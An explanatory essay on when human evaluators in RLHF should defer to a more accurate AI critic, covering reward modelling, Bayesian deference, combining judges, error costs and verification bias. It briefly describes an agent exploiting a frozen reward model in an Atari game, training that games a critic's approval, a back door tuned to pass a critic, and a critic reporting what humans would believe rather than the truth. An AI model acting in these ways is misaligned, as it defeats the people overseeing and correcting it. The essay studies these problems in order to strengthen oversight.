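# Deferring to a More Accurate AI Critic: When It Is Rational and When It Leaves Human Oversight Without Effect

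## How an AI critic enters human evaluation

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgements of the systems' outputs. A person, the evaluator, reads an output, such as a summary or a piece of code, and gives the final judgement on whether it is good, or which of two outputs is better. The record of that judgement is a label, and the AI system being judged is the model under training. Some developers now give the evaluator a second AI system, the critic, which examines the same output and offers a verdict, reasons for one, or both. If the critic is right more often than the evaluator, the evaluator has good grounds to agree with it nearly every time, and it becomes unclear what the human still contributes to overseeing the model under training.

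### From a label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train an AI system on human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs behaviour for which a scoring rule is hard to write, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Because no one could watch everything a learning program does, the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how good a human would find a given behaviour. The program then trained on the reward model's scores, and humans gave feedback on less than 1% of its behaviour.

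The reward model assigns each output a number, r. For two outputs A and B, the predicted probability that a human prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the human had answered at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Random mistakes do limited damage, since they fall in both directions over many comparisons. Consistent mistakes by evaluators are more serious because the fitting procedure cannot distinguish them from preferences, so the reward model learns them too.

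Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general-purpose language model. Their team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

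This is no longer the only way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Developers can also reward a model directly in domains where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Where no such check exists, a human or an AI still has to judge the output, and the reward model only approximates what the developer wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it on an Atari game. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored as good. Errors in the labels can also lead a reward model to score bad behaviour as good,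 and optimisation will tend to push the model being trained towards that behaviour.

### Why critics were added

All of this assumes that the evaluator can tell good outputs from bad ones. Almost anyone can do this for a two-second clip of a robot. It is much harder for a long computer program or a summary of a document that the evaluator has not read in full, and it gets harder as models improve. OpenAI built a critic of ChatGPT's code because the model's errors were becoming subtler and harder for human trainers to spot, according to *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

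Leike and colleagues had proposed a general remedy in 2018, called recursive reward modelling. A developer first trains an agent on a task that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge the outputs of a second agent, which works on a harder task, and the second can help with a third. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, track character development and check the grammar, and the user grades the novel using this material. Each assistant's task is narrower than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling.

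The proposal rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail, for instance when the output is a bare yes or no, since judging such an answer may take as much work as finding it. They argue that the advantage returns once the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would grow into larger mistakes in the next. They also expect the user's share of the evaluation work to shrink at each step, as the user comes to trust the assistants and leaves more of the detail to them. This division of labour is reasonable if the trust is deserved, but the proposal sets no minimum share that the user must keep for their role to count as supervision.

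Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a simple form of assistance in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarise a particular aspect of a text and to write short critiques of such summaries. Human evaluators were asked to find as many flaws as they could in a summary and grade it from 1 to 7. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, ranked by its estimate of how helpful each one was. These evaluators could copy a critique into their answer with a "use" button and then edit it.

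Evaluators with this help found about 50% more flaws. In summaries written by the model itself, they found at least one flaw in 78%, up from 54% without help, and their average grade fell from 5.6 to 4.9. These changes might have come from accepting bad critiques, so Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Assisted evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for those working alone. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the other critiques, and accepted 71% of those from assisted evaluators and 73% of those from unassisted ones, which suggests that the extra critiques were about as sound as the usual ones.

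Evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used and left the rest exactly as the model had written them. Human-written critiques were still helpful substantially more often than the model's, so an evaluator in 2022 had good reason to consider such a critic's suggestions but little reason to let it decide.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could tell flawed answers from sound ones better than they could say what the flaw was, and saw no clear evidence that this gap was smaller in larger models. Such a critic can give a correct verdict with a poor reason, or with no reason that a human could check.

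### One evaluation, step by step

In an example from the same paper, the model under training has to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king called Steve, who gives no orders and does the work himself. The story's last words reveal that he is "Minecraft Steve", a character in a video game, but the model answers that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom.

Suppose the evaluator has to mark this summary as acceptable or flawed. The critic receives the story, the question and the summary, returns the verdict "flawed", and explains that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The evaluator reads the summary, the critique, and as much of the story as she chooses. She may check the story's last line and find the word "Minecraft", or she may decide that the critique sounds plausible and leave the story unread. In both cases she marks the summary as flawed.

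The developer then stores the label with the question and the summary. For each judgement, the database of Christiano and colleagues held the two clips and which one the human preferred, with no field for reasons. Lambert describes a later interface that offered an eight-step preference scale and room for notes, but its developers still reduced the answer to a binary signal before they fitted the reward model. The reward model therefore learns the same thing from this case whether or not the evaluator checked the last line of the story.

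Deference means adopting the critic's verdict because the critic gave it. The evaluator who left the story unread deferred. The one who found the word "Minecraft" gave the same label but did not defer, because she had her own reason for it. An override is a final judgement that goes against the critic's verdict, as when an evaluator considers the omission trivial and marks the summary acceptable. Both deference and overrides can be right or wrong.

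Over-reliance is the narrower kind of deference in which the evaluator follows the critic where it is wrong and she would have been right alone. Suppose the critic had missed the last line and returned "acceptable". An evaluator has over-relied if she would have noticed the video game on her own, but sees the verdict, skims the story and agrees. A single case can rarely establish this, since it depends on what she would have done without help, so researchers compare groups. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes testing whether people with the AI assistant do worse than people without it on the cases the assistant gets wrong.

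### An evaluator at 75% and a critic at 90%

Some AI critics are already more accurate than typical human evaluators. In a fact-checking study reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI rater judged 87.7% of sentences correctly. Individual human raters judged 75.1% correctly, and 82.7% in a later round after practice. A judgement counted as correct if it matched a reference label, which researchers treat as the right answer.

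Suppose an evaluator who is right on 75% of cases when working alone and a critic who is right on 90% judge whether each of 1,000 outputs is acceptable or flawed. If the evaluator ignores the critic, about 750 of her labels will be correct. If she always follows it, about 900 will be, so deferring is clearly better if only accuracy matters.

But if the evaluator always follows the critic, all 1,000 labels are the ones the critic would have produced without her, including the 100 wrong ones. The developer could remove her and get the same reward model for less money. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at around a dollar or more, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent.

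She could try to avoid this by disagreeing now and then. If her overrides have no connection with where the critic is wrong, they make matters worse. Say she overrides 100 of the 1,000 verdicts at random. About 90 of those verdicts were correct and she spoils them, while about 10 were wrong and she repairs them, which leaves 820 correct labels. In general, if she overrides a share q of cases at random, the expected accuracy is

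0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q

At q = 0.1, this gives 82%. Once q exceeds 0.1875, the result falls below the 75% she would have reached by ignoring the critic. An evaluator who disagrees only to show her independence therefore makes the labels less accurate without providing any oversight.

The pair can do better than 90% only if she overrides the critic mainly in cases where it is wrong. The two accuracy figures do not show whether she can identify those cases. An evaluator who is right 75% of the time might catch many of the critic's 100 mistakes, or she might make all the same mistakes herself.

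## The Bayesian case for deference

An evaluator who cannot tell which of the critic's verdicts are wrong still has to decide how far to believe each one. Bayesian epistemology, which uses probability to study rational belief, treats this as a question about credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that a summary is flawed thinks it nine times as likely to be flawed as sound. When a Bayesian reasoner learns a new fact, her new credence in a claim is the one she already had in that claim supposing the fact were true. How far the evaluator should believe a critic's verdict after reading it therefore depends on how likely she already thought such verdicts were to be correct.

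### Treating a critic as an expert

Let F be the claim that an output is flawed, and let P stand for the evaluator's credences before she hears from the critic. She treats the critic as an expert on F if, for every value x,

P(F | the critic's credence in F is x) = x

If the critic reports a credence of 0.8 that the output is flawed, her own credence becomes 0.8 as well, whatever it was before.

The formula only makes sense if one person can have credences about another's credences. *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first presented in 1986) supplies the mathematics by treating a statement about an expert's probabilities as an event, so someone else can assign it a probability.

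*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) uses a weather forecaster to illustrate what it means to treat someone as an expert. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does Elga. He defers to her information, because she has all the relevant facts he has and more, and to her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from those facts. This deference can go wrong if the forecaster is drunk and misreads excellent data, but even a sober forecaster may lack an important fact, such as that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain.

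Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, had separated two corresponding grounds for expert status. A "database expert" earns it by having more information, and an "analyst expert" by being better at working out what one proposition implies about another. The distinction matters because an analyst may lack something that the person consulting her knows. In the cloud-seeding case, Elga should not adopt the forecaster's 5% chance of rain. He should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru, and the formula becomes

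P(F | the critic's credences are C) = C(F | X)

where X is everything relevant that the evaluator knows and the critic does not.

Suppose a user asked for a summary of a story that does not give away the ending, but made this request in an earlier message. The critic, which received only the story and the summary, flags the missing ending as a flaw. Its reasoning may be faultless, but the evaluator should not adopt its credence that the summary is flawed, because she has read the earlier message. She can often add that message to an AI critic's input and run it again, whereas she might have to guess what a human adviser would think if he knew about it.

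Elga thinks that complete deference of either sort is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident of snow, he would believe her, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. He thinks even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because nobody should be certain of their ability to pick out good advisers. An evaluator who follows the critic on nearly every output can therefore, without inconsistency, stop believing it if its judgments become too implausible.

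### Deferring to a critic that doubts itself

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) starts from a problem with the first formula, which philosophers call Reflection when they apply it to all of an expert's opinions. An expert may be modest, meaning less than certain that its opinions are the expert ones. If it is 70% certain of this, someone who supposes that these are the expert's opinions cannot match that 70%, because on that supposition she is 100% certain that they are. Reflection therefore fails. If deference required Reflection, nobody could defer to an expert while leaving open that it might be modest.

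A popular repair, New Reflection, has the evaluator adopt the opinions the expert would hold once it learned that its opinions were the expert ones. This removes the contradiction but permits deference to some very bad experts. Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possibilities, which here can stand for a flawed and a sound output. The evaluator is undecided between them. The critic's credence in a flaw is 20% whenever the output is flawed and 80% whenever it is sound, so it always favors the wrong answer. New Reflection still holds, because if the critic learned that its own credence was 20%, it could infer that the output was flawed, and so could the evaluator. They would then agree completely, although the critic's actual opinions mislead anyone who acts on them.

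Dorst and colleagues propose to define deference through decisions instead. An evaluator defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would prefer to have it made using the expert's opinions rather than her own. They call this condition Value. The critic that always leans the wrong way fails it, because an evaluator who let it bet for her would lose every time. A critic satisfies Value if its credence in a flaw is 90% when the output is flawed and 20% when it is sound, even though it is modest and she would not adopt its exact credences.

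They also prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates, called Total Trust. For any quantity X, such as the number of bugs in a program, and any threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the evaluator's own estimate. If she learns that the critic expects at least five bugs, she should expect at least five too. Both conditions hold exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. That is a demanding standard. A critic can be right more often than the evaluator and still fall short of it, because a count of right and wrong verdicts is only one way to measure accuracy.

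Deference can also be local, covering some questions and not others. Dorst and colleagues would trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The essay *Local Trust*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she reports a probability of 75%. It can still be rational to let her decide if one must choose between her probabilities and one's own before she reports.

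In an invented example, a critic gives outputs a 10%, 75% or 90% chance of being sound, each equally often, and the outputs in these groups are in fact sound 10%, 70% and 90% of the time. Accepting a sound output gains 26 points, accepting a flawed one loses 74, and rejecting an output gains and loses nothing, so accepting is worthwhile only if the output is more than 74% likely to be sound. Going by its own credences, the critic accepts the 75% and 90% groups. It loses an average of 4 points per case in the 75% group and gains an average of 16 in the 90% group, which averages to a gain of 4 points over all cases. An evaluator who knew only that about 57% of outputs are sound would reject everything and gain nothing, so she does better to let the critic decide. But if she can see each credence and knows that outputs rated 75% are sound only 70% of the time, she can reject that group as well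 and gain 5.3 points per case. A critic can therefore deserve her trust in this sense and still make errors that she can correct.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons or be weighed alongside them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the authority's judgement should pre-empt one's own, and Linda Zagzebski extended his account from action to belief. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it. She thinks this is justified when the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out alone. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, holds that an expert's testimony is always one piece of evidence, to be weighed with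 all the other relevant evidence.

Raz supports pre-emption with an argument from track records. Suppose I am wrong more often than the authority over some range of cases, and I form my own view first and then give extra weight to the authority's. Some of my verdicts will change, but in the cases where I still contradict the authority, I will be wrong more often than it is. I can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement pre-empt mine altogether.

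The argument can be tested on the evaluator who is right on 75% of cases and the critic who is right on 90%. If they judge independently, so that the evaluator is equally likely to be wrong about an output whether the critic is right or wrong about it, the expected results over 1,000 outputs are as follows.

| | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right | 675 | 75 |
| Evaluator wrong | 225 | 25 |

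They disagree on 300 outputs, and the critic is right about 225 of these. Random overrides lower accuracy here too. If the evaluator keeps her own verdict in a randomly chosen third of the disagreements, 85% of the labels are correct instead of 90%. Raz is right about an evaluator who overrides the critic without any sign of which disagreements she is right about.

Critics of pre-emption deny that the evaluator must be in that position. Lackey suggests deferring unless one is certain that the authority is wrong. Arnon Keren suggests suspending judgement in some cases of disagreement. If the evaluator withholds a label from all 300 disputed outputs, only 25 wrong labels remain, compared with 100 if she follows the critic. But she also loses 225 correct labels that the critic would have given her, so withholding helps only if a missing label does less harm than a wrong one.

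Lackey's exception works if the evaluator's certainty singles out the critic's mistakes. A defender of replacement can answer that the critic was never an authority for her on those claims. That saves the principle, but the evaluator must then use her own information to decide, claim by claim, whether the critic is an authority. The two views then differ less over which verdict she should give than over how confident she should be in it. If the critic's verdict replaces her reasons, her confidence is 90% whether or not she had reached the same conclusion. Weighing the verdict alongside her reasons gives one figure if she had agreed and another if she had not, and the difference matters whenever a decision depends on how sure she is.

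### Adding the evidence from two judges

To weigh the two verdicts, it is easiest to work with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write c for the critic's verdict, e for the evaluator's own and S for the claim that the output is sound. If the two judges are independent once the true state of the output is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives

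P(F | c, e) / P(S | c, e) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(c | F) / P(c | S)] × [P(e | F) / P(e | S)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds that the output is flawed, based on how common flaws are. The other two factors measure how much more often each judge gives this verdict when an output is flawed than when it is sound.

If half of all outputs are flawed, the prior odds of a flaw are 1 to 1. If each judge is also equally accurate on flawed and sound outputs, a verdict of "flawed" multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 when it comes from the critic and by 0.75/0.25 = 3 when it comes from the evaluator. When both judge the output flawed, the odds of a flaw are 27 to 1, a probability of 96.4%. When the critic judges it flawed and the evaluator judges it sound, the odds are 9/3, or 3 to 1, so the critic is right with a probability of 75%. These results match the table, where the critic is right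 in 675 of the 700 cases in which the judges agree and in 225 of the 300 in which they disagree.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds ± log(0.9/0.1) ± log(0.75/0.25)

Each sign is plus if that judge finds a flaw and minus if not. In natural logarithms, the critic's verdict has a weight of about 2.20 and the evaluator's about 1.10. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that this is the best way to combine any number of independent judges when there are two options, the priors are even and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Each judge with accuracy p gets a vote of weight log(p/(1 − p)), and the option with the greater total weight wins.

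With only two judges, the critic's verdict always carries more weight. The evaluator's judgement can raise the probability that the critic is right from 90% to 96.4% or lower it to 75%. Both are above 50%, so the critic's label is more likely to be correct on each of the 1,000 outputs, whatever the evaluator concludes.

Additional evaluators would change this, because the critic's weight is exactly twice that of one evaluator. Two independent evaluators who both disagree with the critic produce a tie, and three outweigh it at odds of 3 to 1. Elga accepts a similar consequence for human advisers. If 99 people whom I consider as good at arithmetic as I am all get the same answer, and it differs from mine, I should become extremely confident in theirs.

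Adding log odds also differs from averaging probabilities. If the evaluator's probability of a flaw is 75% and the critic's is 90%, the average is 82.5%, which is lower than the critic's estimate even though both think a flaw is likely. Two independent pieces of evidence that point in the same direction should leave the evaluator more confident than either one alone.

The 96.4% figure holds only if the two judges are independent. If the evaluator reads the critic's verdict first and it sways her, her agreement repeats evidence she has already counted. Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence, even when she judges first. When the two disagree and their errors are independent, the critic's verdict is the better bet as long as the critic is more accurate than she is. But the confidence that verdict deserves depends on how accurate the critic is. If its true accuracy is 80% instead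 of 90%, it is right in only 57% of their disagreements.

The evaluator's inability to change the verdict also depends on the even prior. Suppose that only one output in ten is flawed, and that both judges are as accurate as before on each kind of output. The prior odds of a flaw are now 1 to 9. When the critic flags an output, the odds rise to 1 to 1, so the evaluator's judgement decides the verdict. If she also finds a flaw, the odds are 3 to 1 that there is one, and if she finds none, they are 3 to 1 that the output is sound. Marking an output as flawed only when both judges flag it gives 94.5% correct labels. Following the critic alone gives 90%, as does accepting every output. The evaluator's judgement decides flagged cases in this way whenever between about 3.6% and 25% of outputs are flawed. If she always follows the critic in that range, she loses accuracy, even though the critic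 is more accurate than she is on both flawed and sound outputs.

### Cases the evaluator knows better

An accuracy of 75% is an average, and an evaluator may have good reason to think she is much more accurate on some outputs. Elga's account of disagreement allows her to use such reasons. When I learn that an adviser disagrees with me, I should be as confident that I am right as I would have been, before thinking the issue through, that I would be right if we disagreed in these circumstances. Suppose I know that my friend, unlike me, cannot think clearly in hot weather, and I expected her to be the one who is wrong in 80% of our hot-weather disagreements. If we then disagree on a hot day, I should be 80% confident that she is wrong, even if we are equally accurate on average.

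Elga also discusses a case from David Christensen in which two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280. The first may reasonably trust her own answer, because she would have said beforehand that when a friend's answer seems absurd to her, the friend has probably made the mistake. She loses that reason if the friend finds her answer just as absurd and each of them has been right equally often in past disputes of this kind.

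Now let the evaluator recognise a class of outputs, making up 10% of the total, on which she is right 97% of the time. They might be answers about a machine that she repaired for twenty years. Assume that the critic is right on 90% of this class, as it is elsewhere. If she uses her own judgement on these outputs and the critic's on the rest, the overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.907

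Using the reviewer's verdicts for the 100 outputs in this class, and the critic's for the rest, gives seven more correct labels per 1,000 outputs than following the critic throughout. If the two judge independently, they disagree on about 12 of the 100. She corrects about ten of the critic's mistakes and overturns about three of its correct verdicts. When they disagree, the odds are about 3.6 to 1 that she is right, because her verdict multiplies the odds for her label by 0.97/0.03, or a little over 32, while the critic's multiplies the odds for the opposite label by 9.

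The total of 90.7% follows from the size of the class and the two accuracies within it, and does not require independence or an even prior. It is quite sensitive to those accuracies. If she is right on only 85% of these outputs, relying on her own judgment there lowers the total to 89.5%. If the critic is more accurate than usual on them, say 98%, she should defer there too.

She must also be able to recognise the class without relying on her view of the disputed output. Elga excludes a person's detailed reasoning about the issue from the circumstances that count, since otherwise anyone could win any dispute by citing the argument they already believed. She can therefore count the fact that the output is about a machine she knows well, but not her judgement that the answer is wrong and the critic missed it, because that judgement is what is in dispute.

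The evaluator also cannot establish the 97% by assuming that she was right in her past disagreements with the critic. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one friend were entitled to be 70% confident that she was right in each disagreement, she could become extremely confident that she was the better judge just by comparing their verdicts. That would be absurd, because she would have no evidence about who was right. The evaluator therefore needs reference labels for a sample of the disagreements, or some other evidence that does not come from her own verdicts.

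Such evidence is hardest to find where evaluation depends on contested values. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most related questions, so she does not consider Beth equally likely to be right about this one. If Ann set aside her views on all those questions at once, too little of her outlook would remain for her to assess Beth's reliability. Lackey discusses a related difficulty in fields where widespread disagreement threatens human experts' claim to know the answers. When an evaluator and a critic disagree about whether an answer about abortion is fair, the critic's 90% score on a fact-checking test gives the evaluator little reason to defer, but her own certainty is also weak evidence that she has found an error.

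### When one kind of error costs more

In many uses, accepting a flawed output is much worse than rejecting a sound one, though the analysis so far has treated them as equally bad. A program with a security hole can do lasting damage, while a rejected sound program only has to be written again. Suppose that accepting a flawed output does 5 units of harm and rejecting a sound one does 1, and return to the earlier assumptions of even priors and independent judges. The table compares three rules over 1,000 outputs.

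| Rule | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the critic | 50 | 50 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Accept only if both approve | 12.5 | 162.5 | 82.5% | 0.225 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 500 | 50% | 0.50 |

Requiring both approvals makes the decisions less accurate but cuts the expected loss by a quarter. With these costs, accepting an output is worthwhile only if the odds that it is sound are better than 5 to 1 (a probability above 83.3%). The critic's approval alone gives a probability of 90%, which is high enough. If the critic approves the output but the evaluator judges it flawed, the probability falls to 75%, and she should reject it. If the critic judges it flawed, her approval raises the probability to only 25%, so she should still reject it. The evaluator can therefore veto acceptance but cannot approve an output alone.

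She vetoes 150 outputs that the critic would have let through. Of these, 112.5 are sound and 37.5 are flawed, so three out of four vetoes are mistakes. The vetoes are still worth making, because stopping the flawed outputs prevents a loss of 187.5 units, while rejecting the sound ones causes a loss of 112.5. She can therefore veto an output that she believes is probably sound. If the developer records her veto as a judgement that the output is flawed, the label does not match her belief.

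The example also shows why Dorst and colleagues require a trusted expert to be the better guide for *any* decision. Suppose the evaluator has read an output and thinks it 75% likely to be flawed. Her expected loss is 0.25 if she rejects it and 0.40 if she lets the critic decide, because the critic will sometimes approve a flawed output, for a loss of 5. She should make this decision herself, although she would be right to defer to the critic on which verdict is more likely to be correct. If she instead thinks the output 75% likely to be sound, she should let the critic decide, because her expected loss is then 0.20, compared with 0.75 for rejecting the output and 1.25 for accepting it.

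Her veto helps only if she catches enough of the flaws that the critic misses, which independence guarantees here. If she makes all of the critic's mistakes and more, she stops none of the 50 flawed outputs that the critic misses and only rejects more sound ones. Accuracy under the veto rule is still 82.5%, but the expected loss is 0.375, higher than if she followed the critic.

The prior and the relative harm of the two errors matter just as much. If half of all outputs are flawed, her veto is worthwhile when accepting a flawed output is between 3 and 27 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Below a ratio of 3, she should follow the critic, and above 27, she should reject even outputs they both approve. If only one output in ten is flawed and the ratio is still 5, an output that the critic approves and she does not is 96.4% likely to be sound, so she should accept it. These figures don't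 include the time she spends reviewing.

A more accurate critic can also make the evaluator's veto worse than simply following the critic, even if the evaluator herself has not changed. When one type of error is five times as bad as the other and the priors are even, this happens once the critic's accuracy passes 93.75%. At 95%, the expected loss per case is 0.15 for following the critic and 0.175 for the veto rule.

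## What it means for a critic to be more accurate

The calculations so far used a single known accuracy for the critic on every output. In practice, a developer has to estimate that accuracy from past cases with reference labels. The estimate may not apply well to the output the evaluator is judging, and it doesn't measure how serious the critic's mistakes are.

### The average and the case at hand

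Take an invented critic of computer code that is right on 95% of programs. Nine programs in ten are short, and the critic judges 98% of these correctly, but it is right on only 68% of the long ones:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95

An evaluator who is right on 75% of both kinds is the better judge of long programs, but if she knows only the 95% figure, she will defer on those too. The critic's average accuracy also changes with the mix of work. If long programs made up more than about 77% of the total, the evaluator would be more accurate overall, even if her accuracy and the critic's on each kind stayed the same.

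Each program belongs to many groups, and the critic's accuracy may differ between them. A program may be long, written in an unusual language and meant for a hospital. Statisticians call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. Narrow groups resemble the case more closely but contain fewer reference labels, so the evaluator should not always use the narrowest one. If the developer has checked only 25 long programs and the critic was right on 17 of them, its observed accuracy is 68%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 83%. The evaluator's own accuracy of 75% lies inside that range, so these checks are too few to show which of them is better on long programs.

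### Accuracy and loss

Accepting a flawed output can cost more than rejecting a sound one, but costs also vary from one output to the next. Let c be the cost of misjudging an output, and let e be 1 if the critic misjudges it and 0 if not. The expected loss per output is then

E(c × e) = E(c) × E(e) + Cov(c, e)

E(e) is the critic's error rate. The covariance is positive if the critic tends to make mistakes on outputs where they do a lot of harm, and negative if it tends to make them where they do little. Two critics with the same accuracy can therefore cause very different losses.

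Say that 50 of 1,000 programs handle payments and that misjudging one of these costs 100 units, while misjudging any other program costs 1.

| Judge | Accuracy | Where the mistakes fall | Expected loss per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 95% | On 50 ordinary programs | 0.05 |
| Critic B | 95% | On the 50 payment programs | 5.00 |
| Evaluator | 75% | Evenly over both kinds | 1.49 |

The evaluator makes five times as many mistakes as Critic B but causes less than a third as much loss. A test that reports only the share of correct verdicts gives both critics the same score. A random sample of 200 programs would contain about ten payment programs, and the tester would have to look at those ten separately to notice that Critic B had misjudged every one.

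A critic's mistakes might, for ordinary reasons, be concentrated in the cases where they do the most harm. Such cases are often rare, so the critic has been trained on few examples of them. Some people also gain from getting a harmful output accepted. For example, a programmer who wants to hide a back door can try different versions on the critic until one passes. Training a model to earn the critic's approval can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, and the critic's accuracy may then fall as training goes on.

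### Verification bias

Measuring a critic's accuracy requires knowing the truth about the cases it judged, and a supervisor often learns the truth about only some of them. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient was ill, but she may never know if she sends the patient home. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies a decision maker who supervises a machine under this limitation, which the paper calls verification bias. Medical researchers use the same term for a flaw in studies of diagnostic tests, where only some patients receive the definitive examination.

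In their model, each case either calls for action or does not. The supervisor has her own indication of which it is and a recommendation from the machine. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she starts with some credence that it is better. She combines this credence with her indication and the machine's recommendation, and acts if the probability that the case calls for action reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If she acts, she learns whether the case called for action and updates her credence in the machine by Bayes' theorem. If she does not act, her credence stays the same.

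An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A doctor is right 75% of the time. The machine she consults is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and she doesn't know which. Both the doctor and the machine are as accurate for ill patients as for healthy ones. One patient in ten is ill, and she orders a biopsy whenever the chance of illness is at least 10%. So when she and the machine disagree, she follows the machine if she thinks it is more likely than not to be the better one, and otherwise follows her own diagnosis.

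Suppose the machine is in fact better, and she starts out believing this. Among 1,000 patients, the machine flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so biopsies confirm only half of its alarms. Each confirmed alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, but each false alarm divides them by 4, since a worse machine would raise false alarms four times as often. Her credence that the machine is better therefore soon falls below 50%. The machine also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but none of them had a biopsy, so these correct results don't raise her credence.

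She now goes by her own suspicions and orders biopsies for about 300 of every 1,000 patients. These include many whom the machine would have cleared, and she finds that it is right about 270 of the 300. Her credence rises above 50% again, she goes back to following the machine, and its false alarms lower her credence once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her credence oscillates forever if the machine is better and the share of cases that call for action is no higher than a critical value, which is about 27.5% with these accuracies. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an account from the business school where De Véricourt and Gurkan work, points out that the doctor's situation can produce the habit of overruling good algorithms, which researchers often attribute to distrust of machines.

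The opposite failure can occur when the critic is worse than the evaluator and most cases call for action. Suppose the action is putting a program into use, and 800 of 1,000 programs are sound. The evaluator uses a program only if it is at least 80% likely to be sound. A critic that is right 60% of the time approves 480 of the sound programs and 80 of the 200 flawed ones. If she follows it, she sees 480 successes and 80 failures, and under the same updating rule the successes outweigh the failures. The 320 sound programs that the critic wrongly rejected would reveal how poor it is, but nobody runs them. She may therefore become certain that the critic is better than she is, although a run of early failures can make her return to her own judgement and discover the truth. In the model, her belief settles on one answer, with some chance that it is the wrong one.

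Both failures occur only if she draws no conclusions from the cases she did not verify. The better diagnostic machine flags 180 of 1,000 patients and the worse one would flag 420, so she could tell them apart by counting alarms if she knew how common the illness is and how accurate each type of machine would be. An evaluator with a new critic often knows neither. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a supervisor who acts only on her own indication, and afterwards compares the machine's recommendation with the truth, eventually learns whether she or the machine is better. If the machine is better, she makes more mistakes in the meantime. A developer can often avoid these extra mistakes by verifying a random sample of all cases, for instance by running some of the rejected programs in an isolated test environment.

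### Tasks that nobody can check

Random checks only work if someone can find out the truth. For outputs that people cannot reliably judge, a developer has to extrapolate from the critic's record on easier tasks.

Harder tasks may differ from those a critic was tested on, so a critic that scores 98% on short programs could be right on only 68% of long ones. Critics that work differently can also have identical records. One critic might flag an output whenever it is flawed, and another whenever a careful human would find a flaw. The two give the same verdicts wherever a careful human can find every flaw, so more tests on such outputs will not separate them. When a flaw is too subtle for a human to find, the first critic flags the output and the second approves it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a problem of this kind, that of training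 an AI system to report what it knows instead of what a human observer would believe. If developers train a critic on labels from humans who sometimes miss flaws, a critic that predicts human findings will match those labels better than one that finds every flaw.

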